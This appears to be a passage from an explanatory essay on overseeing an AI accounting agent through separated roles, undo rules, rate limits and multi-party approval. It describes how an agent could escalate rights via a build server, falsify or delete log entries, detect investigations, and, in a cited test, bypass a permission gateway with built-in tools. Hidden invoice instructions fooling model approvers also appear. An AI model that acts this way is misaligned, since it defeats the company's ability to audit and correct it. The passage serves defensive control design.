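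Two roles acting together could do more damage than one. If the agent and the recorder were both compromised, the payment might never be logged, but the reviewer would still find it on the bank's statement. If the retention officer helped the agent, a storage lock would prevent the entry from being deleted until the lock expired. A dishonest reviewer would be harder to guard against. The entry would remain in the log, but nobody would act on it until another reviewer took over, which is a good reason to rotate reviewers.

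### How one permission can lead to the others

A table like this lists the rights the company has granted, but an agent may be able to do more. If the agent can replace the program the recorder runs, it can write anything to the log. If it can change permissions, it can give itself every other right in the table.

Write R(x) for the rights that the table gives to x, and E(x) for what x can really do. Then

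E(x) = R(x) ∪ E(y) for every y that x controls

where "controls" means that x can change y's code, use y's login or alter y's permissions. Suppose the agent also fixes bugs in the company's software, and can send new code to the server that builds and installs all its programs. The table still has a "No" under "Append" for the agent, but the agent controls the build server, and the build server controls the recorder and the undo service. The agent can therefore write false log entries and execute its own undos. A company should check E, and not only R, for dangerous combinations.

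Checking whether somebody could ever obtain a given right is easy for five roles with fixed permissions. It can be much harder when users can create new accounts and pass rights on to them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no algorithm can do this check for every possible permission system.

Companies also grant permissions without realising it, as PocketOS did with its web-domain token. Kodathala found another way around a permissions table when testing the aiAuthZ gateway with two agent programs. If the programs' built-in tools for commands, files and web access stayed on, the model used them for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway.

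The company can reduce these risks by keeping the code for the recorder, the undo service and the permission list in a repository that the agent can't change, and by installing it through a separate build server. It could also require two administrators to approve each permission change. Changes that grant rights could take effect a day later, after the reviewer is notified, while changes that remove rights take effect immediately. The recorder should log every change, including temporary ones.

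### Which undos the agent may run alone

If every undo needed a person's approval, the agent would lose much of the benefit of having one. The undo service could carry out a request without approval if it passes four tests:

| Test | No approval needed | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only records that the agent changed in this task and nobody has changed since | Other people's work, or a restore of a whole database |
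| Age | Less than an hour old, and before the day's accounts close | Anything older |
| External effects | Nothing has left the company as a result, and the agent has read nothing confidential under the change | A payment, a message, or a temporary right that the agent used |
| Review | Nobody has questioned the action | A question, a dispute or a legal hold |

Suppose the agent files an electricity bill under "travel" at 10:00 and notices the mistake at 10:05. It can correct this alone. But if a clerk asks about the travel budget at 10:03, the correction needs approval, even though it is just as harmless. This rule matters because someone who can change a record under review may be able to end the review. Kerviel could do this at Société Générale by cancelling whichever fictitious trade an enquiry concerned.

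The undo service should treat linked actions as one. Marking invoice 4471 as unpaid changes only the company's database, but if the agent could do that while Marlow Packaging still had the money, the company might pay the invoice twice. The service should also take the facts about each action from the recorder's log, because a hijacked agent could claim that an old change was recent.

The review test can warn an agent that somebody is investigating it. If the service replies "refused because of a review", a dishonest agent knows to be careful. The service reveals less if it answers every failed test with "waiting for approval", especially if it also sends a few randomly chosen harmless requests for approval.

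Some undos should happen immediately even if they fail a test. If the agent has given a stranger access to the payroll, waiting for approval to remove it gives the stranger more time to use it. The service can remove the access at once and put the case at the top of the reviewer's list. The one-hour limit is also a judgement, and a company whose staff usually notice mistakes within ten minutes could shorten it.

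A rate limit restricts how much an agent can do through many small undos. The gateway in aiAuthZ has limits for each tool, although Kodathala acknowledges that a series of permitted calls can still add up to harm. With a limit of five undos per clock hour, an agent could run five at 10:59 and five more at 11:01. A limit of five in any 60 minutes prevents this. The limit should apply to all copies of the agent together, since 20 copies with five undos each could otherwise run 100 an hour. It should also count the records affected, since a single request could otherwise reverse a thousand changes. A repair agent that tries many fixes could have a higher limit on a test system than on the live one.

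### Approval by two out of three

For the most dangerous requests, such as restoring the whole accounts database, the company could require approval from two of three parties. Suppose each of them wrongly approves a harmful request with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least two approve it is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 1%, this is about 0.03%, or roughly one harmful request in 3,400. Requiring both of two approvers would be stricter, at 0.01%, but less practical. If each approver is away 10% of the time, a company with two approvers will be missing at least one of them 19% of the time. A company with three will have fewer than two available only 2.8% of the time.

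The low risk depends on the mistakes being independent. If all three approvers always make the same mistakes, the chance is 1%, exactly as with a single approver. Between these extremes, suppose that a share s of each approver's mistakes affects all three at once and the rest are independent:

| Share of mistakes in common (s) | Chance that a harmful request gets two approvals |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
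| 10% | 0.12% |
| 50% | 0.51% |
| 100% | 1% |

Even a tenth of the mistakes in common makes the risk four times as high.

Three approvers that run on the same model are probably near the bottom of this table. They learned from the same data, so a hidden instruction in an invoice that fools one is likely to fool the others. The 1% may also be far too low against an attacker, because it is an average over ordinary requests and an attacker can reuse any wording that works. If the agent runs on that model too, the approvers may share whatever fault led to the request.

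Using different models should help, since some models in Kodathala's tests refused attacks that others carried out. But models from different makers may still make the same mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of 27 versions of a program that students had written separately. When run on a million inputs, several versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs were hard for everyone.

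People can share mistakes too. If three managers all read the agent's own summary of the request, one false sentence can mislead all of them. They should get the log entries directly from the recorder. A reasonable group of three would be a clerk, a model from a different company than the agent's, and a fixed program that checks the request against the accounts. Deleting from the log should require one of the two approvals to come from a person.

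### Delay and small offices

An agent that is repairing a failed service may need to undo a change within seconds, before anyone can approve it. The company can allow an emergency undo of the working state and have a person review it afterwards, because the log still shows what happened. It doesn't need to allow emergency log deletions, because they almost never help to repair anything. NIST makes an exception to two-person approval where public or environmental safety requires an immediate response, but few log deletions would qualify.

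A small firm can't employ five people to watch one agent, but it doesn't have to. The undo service and the recorder are programs, and a storage provider's lock can do most of the retention officer's job. The owner could do the reviewer's job daily, and an outside accountant could do it once a month using a statement sent directly by the bank.

A 2016 draft of the FDA's guidance addressed the same problem. If the administrator also had to be responsible for the records, the draft suggested that a second person review the settings and the content. If there was no second person, it recommended that the administrator recheck the work. Rechecking can catch mistakes, but it doesn't stop someone from hiding them, so a firm with one employee and an agent needs the outside accountant more than a large firm does.

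### Approvals that nobody reads

A manager who approves 200 undo requests a day and has never seen a bad one will probably stop reading them. The log will still contain a proper approval for every undo. In one respect this is worse than having no approvals, because a later investigator may take them as evidence that somebody checked the requests.

The four tests help by reducing the number of requests. The company can also measure how carefully people read by adding harmful requests of its own, which the undo service never carries out. This takes more requests than one might expect. If a manager refuses all 20 test requests, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 14%, because someone with that rate would get through 20 without a mistake about one time in 20:

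0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

A company would need about 300 test requests without a mistake to show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Few companies will have done this, so the 0.03% figure for two out of three is better for comparing designs than for predicting losses.

Approvers can also judge a restore better when the request lists its effects. An approver who sees only "Restore accounts to 09:03?" may quickly say yes. If the request also lists the clerk's new invoice, which the restore would delete, and the 12,000 dollars that it wouldn't bring back, the approver can check those effects.

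### An operator who holds every role

All these roles can belong to one company, whose managers can appoint, instruct and dismiss the people in them. WorldCom assigned separate duties to separate people, but they answered to the same finance chief, who had accountants record billions of dollars of running costs as investments. An operator can control all of an agent's overseers even more easily, since programs fill most of the roles and do whatever their owner configures them to do.

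The company therefore has to give at least one role to somebody it doesn't control. The best choice is probably the reviewer, because an outside recorder or storage provider would preserve evidence, but only a reviewer would notice what it meant. Anchors held outside the company would let that reviewer check that the original log hasn't been replaced.

An outsider whom the operator can replace at will isn't very independent either. Sarbanes-Oxley addresses this by requiring a committee of independent directors, instead of the executives, to hire and oversee a listed company's auditor. A company could likewise have such a committee appoint the reviewer for its agents, and no change of permissions would take effect without the reviewer's consent. A firm whose owner is its only director has no such committee, so a bank, a major customer or a regulator would have to insist on choosing the reviewer.
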